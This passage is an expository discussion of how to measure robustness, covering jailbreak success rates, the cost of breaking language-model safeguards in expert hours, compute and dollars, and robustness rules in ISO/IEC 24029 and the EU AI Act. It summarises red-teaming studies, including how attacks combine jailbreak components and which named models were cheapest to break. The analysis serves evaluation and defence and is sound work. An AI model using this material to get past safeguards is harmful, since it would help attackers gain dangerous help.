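Here *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and an answer rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. But a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, so instructions for a weapon that would not work could score 1. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have a similar limit, because the labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the malicious code it wrote would not run. These labels are a reasonable measure of whether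 a safeguard stopped the model from trying, but not of how much an attacker gained.

An attack success rate also weights every request equally. Suppose testers send two models the same 100 requests. Attacks make model A answer ten of them, all asking for insulting jokes, and make model B answer two, both asking for detailed help with a biological weapon. Model A has the higher attack success rate, 10% against 2%, but model B is far more dangerous. Separate rates for each kind of harm would reveal this, and Gray Swan publishes separate benchmark results for chemical and biological misuse. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical requests and a 2.9% chance on biological ones. These figures do not measure how useful the model's answers would be to someone trying to make a weapon.

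Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting separately how fully the model complied, how severe the harm could be and what resources the attack required, because a combined score would hide which of them had changed. They also suggest plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, much as a robustness curve plots errors against ε. For the most severe harms, a precise rate may matter less than a confirmed example. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that attacks are useful for finding dangerous behaviour even when nobody measures how common it is. If a tester gets a model to give accurate, detailed help with a biological weapon, its developers have a safeguard to fix, however many attempts it took.

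## The cost of breaking a safeguard: hours, computation and dollars

An attack success rate does not show how hard the attacker had to work. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give the example of asking two language models to write a defamatory article. The first complies at once and the second on the tenth attempt. With a limit of ten attempts, both have a success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

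Cryptographers call the effort needed to break a safeguard its work factor. Anyone could in principle find a 128-bit encryption key by trying all 2^128 possibilities, but the encryption is secure because this would take about 10^19 years at a trillion tries per second.

Researchers have begun to estimate the work factor of language model safeguards in expert hours, computation and money. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the work factor, as it does for the smallest perturbation that fools an image classifier.

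### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asks its experts to find a universal jailbreak for a model and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two such tests, on leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the earlier model. Breaking the later model took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, and the institute estimates that the second took about 40 times as much effort.

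Both tests covered only requests for help with biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reports that one model's safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Attackers can quickly break the safeguards of models with public weights by removing the refusal training and switching off any filters.

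The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much each company invests in its defences. More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. Across models in a public attack contest, scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The contest measured robustness by attack success rate, so this result does not show how well capability predicts the hours an expert needs. A capable model may be easier to attack if the filter that monitors it is much weaker than the model.

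Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold figure is rough because it compares only two searches, and luck affects how long each one takes. If the time to find a jailbreak varied randomly, like the wait for a radioactive decay, an observed ratio of 42 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with average times that differ by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to about 1,600. The later model was probably harder to break, but nobody can tell from these two tests whether it was five or 500 times harder.

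The expert who took 10 minutes also used an attack that was already public. Without it, breaking the earlier model might have taken hours too. But Davies reports that attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defences improve, so the institute's experts may have been more skilled by the time of the later test. In that case, seven hours understates how much the safeguards had improved. A beginner would take far longer on either model.

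### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. One trillion of them is a TFLOP. Running a language model takes about 2 × *N* × *L* operations, where *N* is its number of weights and *L* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes. This count does not depend on the hardware, and researchers can use it to compare attacks that need very different amounts of computation per attempt.

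They summarise an attack on a model with a risk-compute curve:

1. For each harmful request, the attack makes up to ten attempts and stops when one succeeds.
2. The researchers add up the operations used by the target model, by any model that helps the attacker, and by the judge that decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. For each limit on the number of attempts, they plot the share of requests that have succeeded, which they call the risk, against the average computation spent per request.

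Compute to 50% risk is the average computation an attack uses per request, at the lowest limit on attempts where at least half of the requests succeed. Suppose each attempt uses 5 TFLOPs, 30% of requests succeed on the first attempt, and 55% succeed by the second. Only the remaining 70% of requests need a second attempt, so the compute to 50% risk is 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5 TFLOPs. If the attack never reaches 50%, the figure is infinite.

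Their other summary, average efficiency, is the risk an attacker gains per TFLOP. It can still distinguish between attacks that never reach 50%. The printed formula divides the area under the curve by the largest amount of computation used, which would give an average risk between 0 and 1. But the published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they appear to have been divided by computation again.

The next table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of public models, on 200 harmful requests. The template attack uses ready-made prompts, while the gradient attack needs the model's weights and much more computation.

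| Weights | Template attack: success within ten attempts | Compute to 50% risk | Average efficiency (thousandths per TFLOP) | Gradient attack: success within ten attempts | Compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 8.2 TFLOPs | 59.6 | 99% | 20.0 TFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 TFLOPs | 36.8 | 81% | 173.7 TFLOPs |
| 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 TFLOPs | 23.0 | 73% | 399.7 TFLOPs |

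The template attack succeeds on nearly every request at every model size, but its compute to 50% risk almost triples from the smallest model to the largest. Part of this rise comes from the size of the model itself, since each query to the largest model takes about 15 times as much computation as a query to the smallest. If two models both comply on the second attempt, the larger one has the higher compute to 50% risk even though it refuses no more often. Attackers who use a company's model over the internet pay the company's price, which may not rise in proportion to the computation.

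The amounts of computation are also small. A modern graphics chip can perform hundreds of TFLOPs in a second, so 22.8 TFLOPs is no real obstacle to an attacker. The experiments ran less efficiently, but all ten attempts still took an average of only 9 to 18 seconds per request for the attacks that needed less computation, and about one to three minutes for the gradient attack. Tripling a few seconds of computation adds far less protection than lengthening an encryption key.

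The absolute figures do not fit the paper's own formula either. The judge has 8 billion weights and reads at least 1,800 tokens on average, which should take about 29 TFLOPs per response, more than the reported total of 22.8. Excluding the judge does not remove the mismatch, because ten queries to the smallest model would then take only about 3 TFLOPs, well below the reported 8.2. Comparisons between these figures therefore also need some caution.

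The experiments are more useful for comparing attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three attacks on Qwen3-4B and on a version of it with extra safety training. The extra training raised the cost of two attacks and lowered the cost of the third.

| Compute to 50% risk | Template attack | Attack in which another model rewrites the prompt | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 TFLOPs | 31.3 TFLOPs | never reached |
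| With extra safety training | 24.5 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs | 189.0 TFLOPs |

An attacker who can choose will use the attack that needs the least computation. By this measure, the extra training raised the computation required from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, or about 16%. In the Qwen2.5 family, the computation needed for the gradient attack rises 20-fold with model size, but this hardly matters to someone who can use the template attack. An untested attack may need less computation than any of the three in the study, which included none designed around a particular defence.

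The curves can also cross. Against the prompt-rewriting attack, the original Qwen3-4B was more robust than the safety-trained version when the attacker had little computation, but less robust when the attacker had more. As with robustness curves for images, the choice of model depends on the budget the designers expect an attacker to have. Robustness also varied with the kind of request. For the safety-trained model under the template attack, reaching 50% risk took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

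Later training can weaken earlier protection. Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, has a published copy from each stage of its training. After the stage in which the model learned to imitate good answers, the template attack needed 52.4 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk. After further training on people's preferences and then on tasks with checkable answers, it needed 25.7 TFLOPs. A developer who measures the work factor partway through training may overestimate how robust the finished model is.

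Operations also leave out human work. Somebody had to write and test the template prompts, and the formula counts that labour as zero.

### Attack time against training time

The resources a defender needs also matter. Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work of trying every key but requires almost no extra effort from the defender. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, examines whether machine learning gives defenders a similar advantage. Its experiments use classifiers for images and tabular data, not language models.

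Meyers measures an attack by its time to failure:

time to failure = total attack time / number of failures

The thesis compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to build the model. In an invented example, an attack runs for 50 seconds and causes 500 errors, so the time to failure is 0.1 seconds. If the model took two hours to train, the attacker could cause 72,000 errors in that time. Suppose the designers then train on adversarial examples, which doubles the training time to four hours and the time to failure to 0.2 seconds. The ratio of training time to time to failure is still 72,000.

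Meyers finds that attackers often have the advantage, because the time to generate adversarial examples grows only in proportion to their number. Repeatedly retraining on new attacks is therefore a poor defence for models that are expensive to train. The thesis proposes using the comparison to reject weak designs before anyone spends much on them.

The ratio has to be reported with its two parts, because designers could improve it by buying faster computers for training without making the model any harder to attack. For large language models, it would mostly reflect the enormous cost of training. Comparing the attacker's cost with the extra cost of the safeguards would be more useful, since the company would have trained the model anyway.

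### Dollars

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, launched a public ranking in July 2026 that expresses robustness as a price. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of the time. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They assembled candidate jailbreaks from 67 components, most adapted from public sources. A program combined components at random to make 1,000 candidates, and an experienced attacker chose the combinations for another 500.

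To save money, they first tried every candidate on eight requests per domain and dropped those that succeeded on fewer than half. They tested the rest on 24 new requests with the same threshold, then tested those that passed on all 72. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random candidates | Universal, of 500 expert candidates | Spending per jailbreak found at random |
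|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Each dollar figure is the total spent on testing random candidates against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. These are averages, and a single attacker could spend much more or less depending on luck. If each candidate has the same small chance of working, half of all attackers would find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by the time they had spent about $40, while one in 20 would still have nothing after $174.

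*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates one of these results. It describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. But a jailbreak needs to be universal in only one domain to count towards the $58, and Timm and colleagues found none that was universal in biology.

The average also treats small variations on one jailbreak as separate discoveries. An appendix therefore estimates what a careful attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak. This attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The attacker then tests the survivors on more requests, up to 103 in total, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

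cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V*/*W*) × *r*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that pass the first test, *V* is the number of candidates, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. The factor *r* is 1 if the successful candidates are all different, and higher if they resemble each other.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates pass the first test, one in 50 passes both, and *r* is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate and spends 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $26. If the attacker skipped the first test and made all 103 attempts on every candidate, the cost would be about $155.

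By this formula, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 (chemical) and $206 (cyber), excluding biology. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. The formula ranks cyber as the most expensive of the four domains for Grok, whereas the simple average in FAR.AI's announcement ranks it as the cheapest, at $24 per jailbreak found.

The factor *r* is hard to justify for the attacker the appendix describes, because someone who draws candidates at random finds a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones are alike. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block ten similar jailbreaks with one fix.

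### How far the dollar figures can move

Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs under other assumptions. The size of the first test affected the results most. The next table gives the median cost across the five domains.

| Requests in the first test | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (the standard setting) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

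Grok 4.5 is the cheaper of the two models to break in every row, and the other two models stay above $12,000 at every setting tried, so the ranking of models is much more reliable than the prices. The paper's scale calls safeguards weak below $500 and moderate up to $5,000. The median cost for either model in the table can fall in the weak or moderate range, depending on how the attacker tests candidates.

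Much of the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak comes from statistical checking. Raising the success-rate threshold from 60% to 90% lowers the estimate, even though jailbreaks that good must be rarer, because a success rate near 100% takes fewer requests to confirm. The paper's formula gives 142 requests at 60% and 25 at 90%. An attacker who wants an answer to one question doesn't need to run either test.

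When no universal jailbreak has been found for a model, the appendix gives a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would, by the same arithmetic used for failure-free tests of safety software. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 candidates on average, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost more than $14,200.

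This is a lower bound on the average cost, although they describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the average were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed for $1,420 or less. The bound is also the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain where they found no universal jailbreak, so it doesn't show which is better defended. Testing more candidates without success would raise it, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

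For biology, the automated judges may account for part of the result, because they missed a third of the successes that people identified. At that error rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. But the labelled sample deliberately included many responses that the judges rejected, which may exaggerate the error for strong jailbreaks. The same procedure also found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, an earlier model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80% of the undisguised biological requests before generating any answer, so real protection probably explains much of the difference.

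The bound applies only to random combinations of the 67 components. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, though they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The UK AI Security Institute, which does not restrict its experts in this way, reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's bound. The two results do not conflict, because the institute tested different models, but breaking a safeguard may cost a skilled person far less than the estimate from random search.

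The expert candidates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro support this. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert candidates were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. An expert who knew which components to combine would need only one or two candidates, but the dollar figures would not include the years spent learning to choose those components.

The price also omits the risk of getting caught. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, and a company might close the account of a customer who sent so many harmful requests. The prices don't reflect the value of the answers to an attacker either, because the judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. The UK institute did compare accuracy, and found that its jailbreaks gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

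Companies have released newer models since July. In Gray Swan's published November results for one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, a single attempt has a 5.7% chance of success for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. These rates cannot be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because success on one request is much less than a universal jailbreak.

### Sharing, switching models and automation

A jailbreak can work for everyone who has a copy, whereas breaking an encryption key normally exposes only the messages that the key protects. If someone spends $278 to find a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 others, the average cost is about 28 cents per person, although the recipients pay nothing.

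*Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Evaluators therefore have to consider both the cost of finding a jailbreak and how long it keeps working. A safeguard that costs $300 to break may protect people better than one that costs $3,000 if the developer repairs the first within an hour and leaves the second broken for a year. Developers cannot repair copies of a model whose weights they have already published.

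Attackers can also switch to a weaker model. By the appendix's formula, a universal jailbreak for chemical requests in July 2026 cost $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 but $102 for Grok 4.5. Raising the Claude Fable 5 cost to $1 million would not have affected an attacker who chose Grok 4.5. Fixing Grok 4.5 would have raised the lowest cost among the four models only to $307, the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

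This argument holds only if the weaker model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose. If only the best-defended model is capable enough, its own work factor is what matters. The UK institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay misuse and give society time to prepare, even though other developers will eventually build equally capable models more cheaply.

The work factor can fall even if the model stays the same. FAR.AI's program already combines and tests jailbreaks without an expert, and a better program could learn to choose components as the expert did. A few dollars of computation might then replace seven hours of skilled work. An estimate of the work factor therefore needs a date and a description of the attacker's tools, and developers have to repeat it as those tools improve.

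Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports a newer proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks rather than models. The ratings would reflect how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it applies and how easy it is to deploy, and would work much like CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. An expert might take seven hours to find a jailbreak that anyone can then paste into a chat window. It would count as hard to find in the institute's tests but still be very easy to deploy.

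## ISO/IEC 24029 and the EU AI Act: robustness in standards and law

Researchers can replace a robustness metric as soon as they find a fault in it, but standards and laws need wording that will apply for years to many different products. Two prominent examples are ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks, and Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Neither sets a level of robustness that a system must reach.

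### Part 1: a definition and three kinds of method

ISO and IEC are international organisations that write technical standards. Part 1 of their ISO/IEC 24029 series is a technical report, which gives background and imposes no requirements. It defines robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", including hardware failure (ISO/IEC, 2021). No real system could do this, so the definition is usable only once someone decides which circumstances count. Part 1 leaves that decision to the people doing the assessment.

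It sorts the available methods into three groups:

- Statistical methods measure performance on test data and compare it with a threshold. Robust accuracy and the corruption scores for ImageNet are of this kind.
- Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, as certificates do.
- Empirical methods rely on field trials, observation and expert judgement, so other people may not be able to reproduce the results.

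Each method covers only part of robustness, and ISO/IEC expects evaluators to combine them.

Part 1 also describes a typical assessment. Developers state their goals and metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system met the goals. If it did not, they return to an earlier step and may add goals or change the metrics. Such revisions are reasonable when the first test was badly designed, but a developer could also use them to replace a metric the system failed with one it passes.

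ISO/IEC warns against vague goals such as robustness to inputs unlike the training data. A network may meet this goal completely or not at all, depending on which inputs the testers pick. The improved version of the goal in Part 1 requires inputs from the same domain and refers to a list of metrics, but it doesn't limit how unusual the inputs may be or how far performance may fall.

Most of the listed metrics are ordinary performance measures, such as the share of real cases that a classifier detects. To assess robustness, testers compute one of these measures on a reference dataset and again on changed data, and call the system robust if the drop is "sufficiently low". As with the relative corruption error, a bad model can look robust on this test.

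### Part 2: what to prove

Part 2 is a full international standard on formal methods. ISO/IEC (2023) starts from the domain, the set of inputs a network may receive, which developers describe by attributes with limits. For a system that captures faces, one attribute might be that each face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels. Developers can then try to prove four kinds of property:

- Stability: the output stays the same throughout the domain. Local robustness in a norm ball is one example.
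- Sensitivity: the output varies by no more than a stated amount. This suits networks that predict a quantity.
- Relevance: the network relies on sensible parts of the input, such as the wheels when it recognises a vehicle. Experts may disagree about what is sensible, and ISO/IEC suggests they could vote.
- Reachability: a system controlled by the network can, or cannot, get into a particular state over many steps. For a collision-avoidance network, the state to rule out is a collision.

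Reachability is the closest of the four to the whole-system tests of driving software, but it requires a mathematical model of the environment.

One example of stability in Part 2 is that a network should still label a photograph "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The 5 degrees is only an illustration, and a developer could choose 2 or 20 instead. If a developer runs a verification program on 1,000 photographs and gets 700 proofs, 100 counterexamples and 200 inconclusive results, the network is stable on between 70% and 90% of them, and the developer has to decide how to report that range.

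Part 2 does require that two networks being compared perform the same task, and that the developer use the same criterion, domain and objective for both. Many of the jailbreak comparisons that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised would break a similar rule.

### Part 3: a draft on statistical methods

Part 3 is still a draft, which ISO/IEC lists as under development with voting closed. The draft dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) would require developers to document the domain, the changes they test and the reasons for their thresholds. They would have to test meaningful combinations of changes, such as poor light with rain, as well as each change separately where possible.

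The draft requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment, which makes it harder to adjust the target to the result. But if they set none at the start of a project, they may set them during development based on the network's baseline performance, when they already know roughly what it can achieve.

CLEVER and similar scores use a network's rate of change to estimate the smallest harmful change to its input. The ISO/IEC draft recommends using these scores only to compare models, not as absolute measures. Comparisons can still mislead, because gradient masking can inflate one model's score and not another's. The draft also treats consistently confident predictions as a sign of robustness, although a network can be confidently wrong about an adversarial example.

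The clause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. It describes the error rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation" and names some attack methods, including a single-step gradient attack. It does not specify a norm or radius, or require adaptive attacks. A developer could run the single-step attack on a network that masks its gradients, report a low error rate, and still comply with the clause.

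### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components of regulated products and some systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit. Paragraph 1 of *Article 15* (on the European Commission's website) requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The article then treats accidental problems and deliberate attacks separately.

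| | Errors and faults (paragraph 4) | Deliberate attacks (paragraph 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | The system itself or its environment, including people and other systems | Unauthorised third parties who exploit a vulnerability |
| Requirement | "As resilient as possible" | Resilient, with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Measures mentioned | Backups, fail-safe plans, control of harmful feedback loops | Where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality |

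Article 15 of the AI Act covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for resilience to errors and faults. Most machine learning papers use "robustness" mainly for resistance to adversarial examples, which the draft of ISO/IEC 24029 Part 3 also includes in the term. A company that reports only robust accuracy in a norm ball therefore has some evidence for the cybersecurity requirement in paragraph 5 of Article 15, but very little for the robustness requirement in paragraph 4.

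Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking bodies to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not name cybersecurity, set a deadline, or require the Commission to adopt any resulting benchmark.

Under Article 15(3), providers (the companies that develop a system or have it developed) must declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the accuracy metrics they used. Article 15 has no equivalent rule for robustness metrics. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the level of robustness that the provider tested, but it does not name a metric.

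### Standards and dates in late 2026

The European Union intends technical standards to supply the missing detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a system developed according to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following ISO/IEC 24029 does not by itself create this presumption.

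The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the topics include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reports that the work was originally due by August 2025.

The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. Serbia's standards institute (ISS) is adopting the same text, and its entry, *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), shows that the comment period closed on 6 January 2026. The entry describes the framework's requirements as high-level and horizontal (applying across sectors), so the finished standard may not set thresholds for particular products. CEN's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026 and is not yet harmonised. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a standard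 on quality management as published.

Because of these delays, and because national authorities were also late, the EU postponed the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets two new dates for the high-risk requirements, including Article 15:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment and credit assessment.
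- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A manufacturer that sells its first unit in July 2028 can therefore keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15. The regulation also lets some systems satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with a separate EU law on digital products. For products such as medical devices, the Commission may limit parts of the Act where existing safety law gives equal or better protection.

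### A chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a company makes a high-risk medical device that flags chest X-rays showing signs of a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. Before it can report a robustness figure, it has to make at least these choices:

1. Domain: which X-ray machines, hospitals and patients the device is for.
2. Performance measure: overall accuracy, the share of sick patients detected, or something else.
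3. Changes: for example tilted patients, image noise, low exposure or a new brand of machine, alone or combined.
4. Range: how large each change may be and, if the company wants a failure rate, how often it occurs in the operational profile.
5. Expected response: whether the device has to give the right answer or may pass a difficult image to a person.
6. Summary: the average over all changes or the worst result.
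7. Threshold: how much performance the device may lose.
8. Sample: how many images to test and how much statistical confidence to require.
9. Attacker: what an attacker wants and can alter, and which attacks to try.

These choices can decide the outcome. In an invented test, 100 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. On normal images, the device detects 95 of them and wrongly flags 45 healthy patients. On low-exposure images, it detects 80 and wrongly flags 27.

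| Measure | Normal images | Low exposure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 95.3% | +0.3 points |
| Balanced accuracy (average over sick and healthy patients) | 95.0% | 88.5% | −6.5 points |
| Sick patients detected | 95% | 80% | −15 points |

If the company allows a loss of 5 points, the device passes on overall accuracy and fails on the other two measures. All three are standard choices listed in Part 1. Overall accuracy hides the problem because the large majority of patients are healthy, and the device gains more correct answers on them than it loses on sick patients.

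The company could measure detection of sick patients and still pass by averaging the losses across conditions. If detection falls by 15 points with low exposure, 2 with noise, 1 with a new machine and not at all with tilted patients, the average loss is 4.5 points. A small sample also leaves the detection rate uncertain. With 100 sick patients, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 87%, at 95% confidence.

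The fifth choice can also produce a pass, because the draft of Part 3 accepts that a system may achieve robustness by detecting unusual conditions and handing over to an operator. That may be the safest design for dark images, but a device that handed over most of its images would save the radiologist little time, even though it would rarely be wrong.

For deliberate attacks, the company has to consider who might alter an X-ray, such as a clinic that edits images to justify billing for treatment. Such a clinic is a legitimate user of the device, so it is unclear whether it counts as an unauthorised third party under paragraph 5.

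### Fixed metrics or open wording

The case for fixed metrics is that people outside the company can check them. If the rules required the device to lose no more than 5 points in detection of sick patients at half the normal exposure, an inspector could repeat the test and get a clear answer. Under the "appropriate level" wording, the inspector first has to show that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. Open wording also lets competing companies report figures that nobody can compare, and a careful company may look worse than one that chose an easy test. Without a harmonised standard, companies also have the burden of finding their own way to demonstrate compliance.

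Open wording avoids writing a poor metric into law. If legislators had adopted the average certified radius in 2020, when it was becoming a common score, companies would have had a legal reason to improve results on easy images and neglect hard ones. A legal minimum for robust accuracy in an L-infinity ball might have pushed the X-ray company towards adversarial training, which could make its device worse on low-contrast images. Part 1 describes the assessment of neural network robustness as an open area of research. Laws are also slow to correct; the EU needed a new regulation even to change the dates.

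Putting robustness thresholds in standards is a compromise, since standards bodies can revise them without a change in the law. But the European standard on robustness is more than a year late. If it leaves thresholds to the user, as the ISO/IEC 24029 series does, the company under assessment will still choose the threshold it has to meet.

Writing a poor metric into a standard or law is most dangerous when a single number covers every high-risk system, and much less dangerous when the rule covers one type of product with a known failure. The X-ray device's users care about missed patients, and low exposure is an ordinary fault that testers can reproduce, so a fixed limit on the additional patients missed at low exposure would be fairly safe. Regulators have less reason to settle on one norm or radius for adversarial examples. They could instead require companies to record the threat model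 and threshold before testing, and to let an independent team try adaptive attacks.
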